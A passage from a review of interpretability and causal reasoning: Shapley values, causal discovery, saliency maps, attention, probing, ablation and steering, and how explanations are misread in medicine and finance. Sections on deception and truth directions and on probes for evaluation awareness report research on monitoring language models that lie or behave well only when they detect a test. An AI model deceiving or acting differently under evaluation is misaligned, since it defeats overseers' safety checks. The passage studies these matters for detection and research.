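In the running example, with x2 as the possible confounder, the first step leaves x1 − 0.9·x2. The second leaves y − 1.8·x2, which equals 2·(x1 − 0.9·x2) + noise, so the slope is 2, the true effect of x1 in the original story. The analyst would get the same slope even if an earlier predictive model had been f_b, which splits the weight between the two inputs.

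For advertising, the method found no evidence of an effect, with a P-value of 0.85. The simulation's code confirms that the effect is zero, which a high P-value alone cannot prove. The method needs some variation in spending that the confounders do not explain, and the simulation provides it by multiplying usage by a random number between 0.90 and 0.99. If usage and upgrades had determined spending exactly, the first step would have left no variation in spending to analyse.

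The same method failed for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect even after Dillon and colleagues adjusted for all seven of the other inputs, because none of these fully captures how much a customer needs the product. More records would not have corrected this. The method also cannot discover the causal order. If the data in the running example came from y → x1 → x2, it would still estimate an effect of 2 for x1, although the true effect would be 0.

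Sales calls need a different correction. They affect renewal partly by leading to further interactions with the customer, which were another input to the model. Adjusting for these interactions removes part of the effect the company wants to measure. Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP values were closer to the truth.

They advise analysts to adjust for an input when unsure, because wrongly adjusting tends to hide real effects while failing to adjust tends to produce false ones. This is not a safe general rule. In the school example, adjusting for last year's grade but not family income opens a path that could make useless tutoring appear to work.

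The company could randomly assign different discount offers. Where random assignment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness. For example, a company that cannot assign customers to use a new feature can email a random selection of them, encouraging them to try it. It can also compare groups that received a change at different times, or customers just above and just below a cut-off, such as $5,000 in monthly revenue.

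### Shapley values that use causal knowledge

Some researchers have put causal information into the scores themselves. *Causal Shapley values* define the prediction for a known set of inputs S as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here the analyst imagines setting certain real quantities, which also changes any inputs they influence. Marginal replacement uses the same notation for changing certain numbers in the record while leaving the others as they were.

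*Asymmetric Shapley values* keep conditional replacement but use only the orders in which the analyst learns known causes before their effects. The two methods give these scores for f_a at x1 = x2 = 1.

| Relation between the inputs | Causal Shapley values of x1 and x2 | Asymmetric Shapley values of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x2 influences x1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
| x1 influences x2 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
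| A hidden cause influences both | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |

When x2 influences x1, the asymmetric method uses only the order that starts with x2, so the score of x2 equals its total effect. The score of x1 is only 0.2, although raising x1 by one unit would raise the prediction by 2. This is because the score counts only how far x1 is above the value expected given x2.

When a hidden cause produces the correlation, neither input precedes the other, so the asymmetric method averages over both orders. It then gives x2 a score of 0.9, even though x2 affects neither x1 nor the output. Li and colleagues consider it unclear whether asymmetric Shapley values represent causal effects, and this case supports their doubt.

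Causal Shapley values avoid that mistake, but the analyst has to know which row of the table applies. Bucur (2025) mentions that Wang, Zhang and Fu used a method called Direct-LiNGAM to learn the whole causal diagram from data, then used it to compute causal Shapley values. Direct-LiNGAM requires noise that does not follow a bell curve, so it could not recover the order in the running example. It also assumes no hidden confounders.

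Even when they use the correct causal relation between the inputs, causal Shapley values describe effects on the prediction, not on the outcome. In the order y → x1 → x2, x1 influences x2, so the scores are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Raising x1 would raise the output of f_a by 2 per unit but would have no effect on y.

### Causal diagrams of a model's behaviour

Even claims about the model can have hidden confounders when they concern something other than its raw inputs. A network that classifies birds receives pixels, but an ornithologist may want to know whether it responds to wing shape. Birds with a certain wing shape may also have a certain colouring, and the network might respond only to the colouring. LIME and SHAP can highlight the wing, but they cannot separate its shape from its colouring because both occupy the same pixels.

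Sani and colleagues therefore learn a causal diagram that contains the network's output and features that people can understand, such as wing shape. They need the network's predictions and a label for each feature in each image, but not access to the network. The FCI algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are unrelated, either in the data as a whole or among cases that share the values of certain other features. It then uses these results to determine the direction of some of the remaining links. Sani and colleagues supply one fact in advance, that the output does not influence what is in the image.

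| Link in the diagram | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | The feature influences the output |
| feature ↔ output | A hidden variable influences both |
| feature o→ output | The feature influences the output, a hidden variable influences both, or both are true |

They tested the idea on 5,000 simulated images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Each image had a response of 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 was 38 per cent with neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 88 per cent with only a vertical bar, 78 per cent with only a circle, and 98 per cent with both. Rectangles had no effect, but they were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars. A neural network trained on the pixels predicted the response correctly for 81 per cent of new images, which is about the highest accuracy possible given the randomness in the responses.

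Sani and colleagues then left circles out of the list of features, as a researcher might do by mistake. FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output. It linked rectangles to the output only through a hidden variable, which was the missing circle. FCI could infer this from the horizontal bars. Among images with the same vertical bars, horizontal bars were unrelated to the output, but they became related to it when rectangles were also held fixed. A collider produces this pattern, so the arrow between rectangles and the output had to point into rectangles. Since the output cannot put a rectangle into an image, something else must influence both.

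The method assumes variables that appear unrelated have no causal link. It would therefore miss both switches of the staircase lamp from the earlier example. It also assumes that no feature exactly determines another and that there are enough images for reliable statistical tests.

Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort real photographs of birds into nine groups, and it classified 87 per cent of the test images correctly. They combined 312 labelled attributes into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. FCI most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as possible causes of the network's output. For a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most consistent possible causes were collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), fluid around the lung (effusion) and infiltration, an abnormal density in the lung. Sani and colleagues found these results plausible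 but said they had no expertise in birds or lungs.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than the simulation. It used only 239 images, and the researchers chose the healthy comparison images because the radiologists' reports listed no findings. Any image with one of the three conditions therefore came from the pneumonia group. A network that recognised this group by some other sign, such as a difference between scanners, would also give outputs associated with those conditions. FCI can sometimes detect such a hidden variable, but its results are often inconclusive. Here, the links from these conditions to the output varied between "cause" and "possible cause" across the resampled data.

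Sani and colleagues suggest checking such diagrams by editing the images. If software could realistically add fluid to a healthy patient's X-ray, changing only what the fluid would change, a researcher could run the network on both versions and see whether the diagnosis differed.

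## Correlations read from inside neural networks and language models

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*, and passes them on. An analyst with access to the network can record the activations and see which vary with the output or with some property of the case. There are usually far more activations than inputs, and many are strongly correlated with each other.

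Suppose f_a = 2·x1 runs as a small network that first stores both inputs, as h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and then returns 2·h1. In the records, h2 has a correlation of 0.9 with the output, and an analyst can read x2 exactly from h2, but the network does not use h2 to compute the output. To discover this, the analyst has to change h2 while the network runs, keep h1 fixed, and see that the output stays the same.

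### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the attributions in a picture or text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains the model, even when the map highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird. An edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

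"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests of whether a saliency map shows what a network has learned. In the first, the analyst replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and draws the map again. In the second, the analyst shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them, which can memorise those images but does no better than guessing on new ones. If the map stays the same in either test, it cannot be showing what the original network learned.

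Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight larger regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps did not change even when every layer was random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several groups of layers had become random, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores was still similar to the original. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map shows the shape of the picture whatever the gradients are.

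Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly confounds these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even if the method works. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both the images and what the trained network has learned.

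To avoid this, they designed tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a certain group. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this test, though the evidence consists mainly of example maps.

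Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. Passing it shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a newer type of image classifier.

### Attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with high attention weights, which pass the most information to later layers, are responsible for the output. They mostly used LSTM networks, which read text word by word and were common before today's language models.

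They first compared the weights with two other scores, gradients and the change in the output after deleting each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.3 with the deletion scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradients was about 0.65. The difference may be partly because an LSTM's activation at one word already contains information about its neighbours, so a high weight there need not mean that the word itself matters.

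Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights suggested that "waste" was largely responsible for the prediction. They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

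In a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the network computes attention weights from the text, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. A search for new weights separately for each review may find combinations that no trained network would produce. They also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

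They therefore trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. Next, they gave the weights from each network to a simple model that sees each word on its own. The table shows this model's F1 scores on four tasks. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect model.

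| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| From the original network | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| From the second network | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the tasks. These results are evidence of an association between the original weights and useful words, but they do not show that the original network's output depended on the weights.

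The two experiments with alternative weights support different conclusions. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights inside one network and showed that its output for a given review hardly depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second network is a different model with similar predictions, as f_b is to f_a. It shows that a network can make similar predictions with different attention weights, but it doesn't show which words the first network used.

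Later results suggest that the task and the training affect how easily alternative attention weights can be found. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that they are harder to find when the network also learns to predict hidden words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an apparently unsuccessful attempt to train second networks with such weights to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

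### Probes and control tasks

A *probe* is a small classifier that an analyst trains to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun from the activations for that word. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to find the answer, but the probe, rather than the network, may be doing much of the computation.

To measure how much a probe can learn by memorising words, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

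| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest is nearly as accurate at memorising. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

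Control tasks rest on the assumption that the network's activations cannot help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Activations that identify words clearly can make the labels easier to memorise. The paper's own probing method reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

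Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show that the network uses what the probe finds. In the small network above, a probe can read x2 from h2 without memorising anything, even though h2 has no effect on the output.

### Erasing and replacing internal values

To test whether a network uses an activation, an analyst has to change the activation and run the rest of the network. *Ablation* removes the activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. *Activation patching* replaces it with its value from a run on another input. *Steering* adds a fixed amount in some *direction*, a particular combination of activations.

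*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses whether a second noun is singular or plural as an example of a property that should not affect the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the second noun is "cabinet", and a probe might detect from the activations that it is singular. To test whether this affects the verb, the analyst can replace those activations with the ones for "cabinets" from another run. If the model is still as likely to continue with "are", the activations copied at that point in the network do not affect the verb.

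Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, carried out a test by erasure on BERT, a language network that predicts words from their context. One property was whether a word begins a phrase. The method works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations that BERT uses for its word predictions.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too. Repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.
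4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining activations.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Property | Most common answer | Probe | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
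| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |

A probe of BERT detects where phrases start far better than chance, yet BERT predicts words just as well after that information is erased. Erasing part-of-speech information makes its predictions much worse. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of erasing the property.

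This does not prove that BERT never uses phrase starts, because earlier layers may have used them already. The task was also easy for BERT, because its input included the words it had to predict. When those words were hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered the accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.5.

When erasure has an effect, correlation can again mislead the analyst. Suppose the analyst erases x2 from the small network. The first round removes h2. But h1 still predicts x2, with a correlation of 0.9, so the second round removes h1 too. The output is now constant, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the network relied on x2. If the network also had hundreds of other activations, removing two random directions would do little, so the random control would not reveal the mistake.

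In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restore the erased property and retrain the later layers. If accuracy recovers, they take this as evidence that the missing property explains the damage. In the small network, the later layer could learn 1.8·x2 and recover 81 per cent of the variance of the original output. The control would therefore seem to confirm that the network had used x2.

### When an intervention misleads

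An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Setting h1 = 1 and h2 = −1 does this in the small network, much as shuffling creates impossible records. Patching uses activations that occurred, but their combination with the other activations may still be new. In such a state, a change in the output may reflect a general breakdown rather than the property under study.

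An unchanged output can mislead too, because a network may have a backup. Suppose it stores x1 twice and uses the second copy whenever the first is zero. Setting either copy to zero would not change the output. Only setting both to zero would show that the network depends on x1.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives some evidence that testing a single layer can miss an effect. In open language models, steering along directions that separate test prompts from ordinary use changed behaviour only when the steering was strong and covered several layers. But stronger steering is also more likely to break the model, so analysts need to compare it with equally strong steering in random directions.

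### Directions for deception, truth and refusal

Researchers often look for a direction in the activations of current language models that separates honest from deceptive answers, hoping to catch deception that the text alone does not reveal. A monitor can use such a direction if it reliably indicates deception, even if it doesn't cause the deception. But changing activations along that direction to make a model honest works only if the direction affects whether the model deceives.

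Steering models along directions that detect lies has so far had mixed effects on lying. *Rift* (2026) describes a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.93. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, adding this direction did not make the model lie coherently, and subtracting it from deceptive runs restored the truth in none of eight attempts. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), by contrast, steering along a deception probe reduced dishonesty on multiple-choice questions by 22 per cent in one direction and increased it by 27 per cent in the other.

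Directions for correct answers show a similar disagreement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found such a direction in Qwen2-7B using 200 questions and tested it on 617 others. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest the other way had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Five other models also showed an effect specific to the learned direction.

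*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a direction for refusing to answer had a causal effect, but one for correctness had no comparable effect. Pushing towards correctness and pushing away from it gave similar results, which suggests that the size of the disturbance mattered more than its meaning. The pushes were also much larger than those in *The Confidence Manifold*. The strongest was about 1.8 times as long as a typical activation vector, compared with about a quarter of its length in the other study. The models differed too, so it is unclear which difference was decisive.

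Removing a direction can even have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small model that, at one stage of its training, did worse than chance at choosing between names. A direction in its activations encoded whether a name had appeared before, and the researchers considered whether this caused the errors. If so, removing the direction should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7 to 29.0 per cent, and to 23.0 per cent when they subtracted four times as much. Doing the same with random directions made little difference.

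The best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The range ran from the direction of a classifier that accounts for how the activations vary together to the *mean difference*, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering, which tended to be closer to the mean difference.

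The flour example suggests a possible reason. In that example, the best detector is x1 − x2, the weight of the full bowl minus the weight of the empty one. But on average, bowls with a lot of flour differ from bowls with little flour only in x1. Adding the detector's direction to the measurements raises x1 and lowers x2, as if the cook had added flour and also switched to a lighter bowl. Adding the mean difference raises only x1, as extra flour would.

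Researchers can also divide a probe's direction into smaller parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into many features and changes them individually. Changing some features altered the probe's reading but not the model's true-or-false answer. Changing others consistently altered both, so a probe can combine features the model uses with features it does not.

The choice of outcome also matters. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using each as both a detector and a steering vector. They distinguish changing how the model perceives a text from making it show the behaviour, and report that the two measures can disagree outright.

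### Probes for awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test would make safety tests unreliable. Researchers therefore train probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The two kinds of prompts usually differ in other ways too, since tests often consist of multiple-choice questions and ordinary users write more casually.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format. Devbunova trained a probe on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using standard test questions and ordinary chat prompts. She then applied it to chat prompts that another model had rewritten as test questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of these as tests, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting chat prompts in a formal tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding mainly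 to the layout.

When the training data included both formats for both purposes, the error on the rewritten prompts fell to 7.2 per cent. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe had learned the purpose. However, the test items and the chat prompts came from different datasets, and the probe may have learned some other difference between them. The experiment also did not test whether changing the direction would change the model's behaviour.

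The wording of the prompts that define the direction matters just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task the same and wrote six ways to present it as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs. For each pair, he calculated a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and measured how well it separated other test prompts from real user requests.

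The score rose with model size for one pair (a correlation of 0.94) and fell for another (−0.82), although the two pairs differed only in how they described ordinary use. Overall, 21 pairs gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and Noël could reproduce both results by changing the wording.

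Four models are very few for a correlation, but Noël got similar slopes from separate halves of the test items. He also found that directions with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. He recommends using many wordings, because adding more test items does not solve the problem.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) combined a probe with an intervention. They calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In each of six open models, the direction separated test prompts from user prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, though at some other layers it did worse than chance.

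Another model then rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how clearly it indicated that the answering model was treating the prompt as a test. For each of the six answering models, at least 93.9 per cent of answers got a 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models it was no higher than for random directions. With so few ratings above 0, a strong correlation would have been hard to find.

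Yet pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side did raise the average rating in three of the four steered models, by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points. Results for the fourth, Qwen3-32B, were irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation vector.

The phrase-start probe was accurate, but erasing what it found had no effect. Here, the probe hardly predicted what the models wrote, but steering along its direction changed their writing. The steering result still does not show that the models behave differently when tested. The direction comes from prompts about an AI evaluator, so adding it may only make a model more likely to write about evaluation. A stronger test would measure whether steering changes a behaviour that safety researchers care about, such as following a harmful request.

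### Models behind an interface

Many people can use a model only by sending it inputs and reading the answers. They cannot compute gradients, train probes or replace activations, but they can change the input. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, class methods that change the input as counterfactual and note that they suit black-box models.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) presents ReX, a tool that uses occlusion to look for a small set of pixels that still produces the same label when the rest of the image is covered. The sets it found averaged about 5 per cent of the image, though 0.03 per cent was enough for one photograph of a ladybird.

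The method assumes that pixels are causally independent. Chockler and colleagues defend this by pointing out that covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels that show its eye. They accept that the assumption fails for data in tables, where one quantity may influence another. Even with pictures, ears and eyes are still correlated in the training images, so a classifier may respond unpredictably to a picture that is 95 per cent covered.

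The same approach works for a language model that an auditor can access only through an interface. If an employer uses one to assess job applications, the auditor can change only the applicant's name and compare the assessments. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to send each version many times to separate the effect of the name from chance. A consistent difference would show that the name affects the assessment, but not how the model processes the name.

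## How explanations are misread in medicine, finance and research

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score. To find out how often this happens, researchers have asked people what they conclude from explanations they are shown, and have checked the claims in published papers.

### Data scientists and planted errors

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then built these problems into a test with census records from 1994 and a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists explored the records and the model with an explanation tool and answered questions about them. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up one curve per input.

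| Problem | How it appeared in the test | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age changed to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." listed separately | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
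| Old data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests. Even so, each of the four problems in the records themselves went unnoticed by at least seven of the eleven participants. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

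The model's predictions jumped at age 38. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed the model's behavior correctly, but the jump came from the altered records and was not evidence about actual 38-year-olds. Another participant compared averages in the records, found that they matched the SHAP scores, and gave the highest confidence rating. Both came from the same altered records, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

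In a follow-up survey, Kaur and colleagues showed charts from the same models to 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared at the top. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they trusted the explanations about as much as the others did and were about as willing to deploy the model. For any given type of chart, at most 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the scores represented, and about half did not understand them at all.

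Some participants made up causes for what they saw. One approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit assets, but the chart contained no information about inheritance. Another found it sensible that a married, college-educated person had a high predicted income, although the chart had the wrong names on it.

The survey had no group that worked without a tool, so it does not show that the tools made anyone's judgement worse. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

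### Readers without technical training

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, recruited 200 people in Britain online and showed them explanations of models that predict a high or low risk of chronic disease. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but did not contain the information needed to decide the other.

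For example, one bar chart showed the importance of seven measurements. Readers could confirm from it that glucose was the most important, but they could not judge whether higher body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars had no plus or minus signs.

Participants understood such importance charts better than counterfactual explanations or the model's own structure, but they were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised that the question could not be answered from the chart.

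The explanations exactly described the models, a small decision tree and a logistic regression, so the mistakes cannot be due to inaccurate explanations. Some participants may have relied on what they already knew about body weight and disease. A patient or a loan applicant would probably also rely on prior knowledge.

The question about body mass index concerned only the model's output. Someone who cannot tell from a chart whether an input raises or lowers the prediction has even less basis for using the chart to decide whether to lose weight.

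### Claims in research papers

Researchers make similar mistakes in print. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the data, not just about the model. In one, the researchers took SHAP scores to reveal what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and used them to advise managers. Such advice assumes that changing those factors would change satisfaction, even if the word "cause" never appears.

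The 42.5 per cent includes claims about association as well as causation. *Position* (2024), a paper on causal inference, collects several counts of causal wording in observational health research, most of which involves no machine learning. In four leading journals of obesity and nutrition, 31 per cent of the observational papers from 2006 used inappropriate causal language in the title or abstract. A language-processing model detected direct causal language in about 32 per cent of some 38,000 observational studies in the medical database PubMed. Authors who describe SHAP results in causal terms are therefore following an old habit, though a chart that ranks "important" inputs probably encourages it.

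*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article on exploratory analysis in medicine, warns that authors may describe important inputs as causes of disease without realising it. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, states that a high score for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing that factor would change the chance of a birth. However, it recommends using the scores to counsel patients. A patient who hears that one measurement lowered her predicted chance may take it for a cause, especially if nobody passes on the warning.

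Of 187 papers that applied explanation methods, 152 reported no evaluation of the resulting explanations, according to *What's meant by explainable model* (2023). Ninety-two of those 152 papers used SHAP.

Besides the misstatement about "the underlying phenomenon", *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists two others from published papers. One is that an input caused the prediction to be above zero, and the other is that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's score. The paper says neither is justified without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

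The second statement is wrong for a simpler reason. When x1 is 3, f_a = 2·x1 gives x1 a marginal Shapley value of 6, but raising x1 by one unit adds only 2 to the output, whatever we assume about the data. The first statement can be defended in a limited form if the analyst has replaced the input and seen the prediction fall to zero or below, but even then it is a claim only about the model.

The same paper proposes that authors report ten things:

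- *About the question:* the model and the exact output they are explaining, what counts as an input, and the baseline.
- *About the method:* how they fill in absent inputs, the path or sampling plan, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and the number of samples with the resulting uncertainty.
- *About the evidence:* a sanity check such as randomising the model's parameters, measures of how faithful and how stable the scores are, and the known failures that may apply.

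These details would let another researcher reproduce a score and decide what it measures. But a paper could include nearly all of them and still present x2 as a cause of y. Causal misreading appears only in the last item, as one of the failures to consider. It would help to add an item on whether each claim is about the model, the data or the effect of changing something in the world.

### Asthma and pneumonia

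The rule about asthma in the 1990s pneumonia model accurately described what the model had learned, and it was a good reason not to let the model decide which patients to send home. But a reader who did not know that patients with asthma had received intensive care could have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, or that patients with asthma can safely stay at home.

Deleting asthma from the inputs would not necessarily make the model safe. Another input correlated with asthma, such as wheezing, could produce part of the same pattern, and asthma would no longer appear in the explanation.

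### X-rays from different hospitals

Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could use differences between hospitals. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were pneumonia cases, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images by source alone would therefore predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86.

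Another network identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Its heat maps highlighted the corners of the images and the metal markers that technicians use to label left and right.

These heat maps showed that an image contains enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Similarly, an accurate probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by varying the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. A large difference made a network more accurate on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from a third.

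A doctor who sees a metal marker highlighted will suspect the network, because nobody would conclude that a marker causes pneumonia. A model's misleading use of asthma is harder to recognise as a fault because people can easily think of medical reasons why asthma might matter. Covering the markers would not necessarily fix the X-ray networks either, since many other parts of the images differed between hospitals.

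### Whether an explanation should persuade

In medicine, people often want explanations so that staff will trust a system. Hildt describes a network in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers, without an explanation, when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The network recognised cases faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer, but in a randomised trial the alerts did not significantly increase how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised.

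Hildt thinks the lack of explanations may have contributed, along with poor training and frequent false alarms, but no study has examined the reasons. Even if explanations made dispatchers follow more alerts, that would help only when the alerts were right. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey trusted explanations with the wrong names on them, so a persuasive explanation might also lead dispatchers to follow false alarms.

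### A test by Bank of England staff

Banks use the same explanation methods. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) examine the assumption that a model's inputs are independent. Their views are not necessarily the Bank's.

Cickovic and Serafino generated data with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 between pairs. They trained four types of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. They repeated this 500 times and compared the rankings with the true weights, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order.

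The rank correlations were close to 1 when the inputs were independent, but the medians typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the inputs were correlated, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three strongest inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

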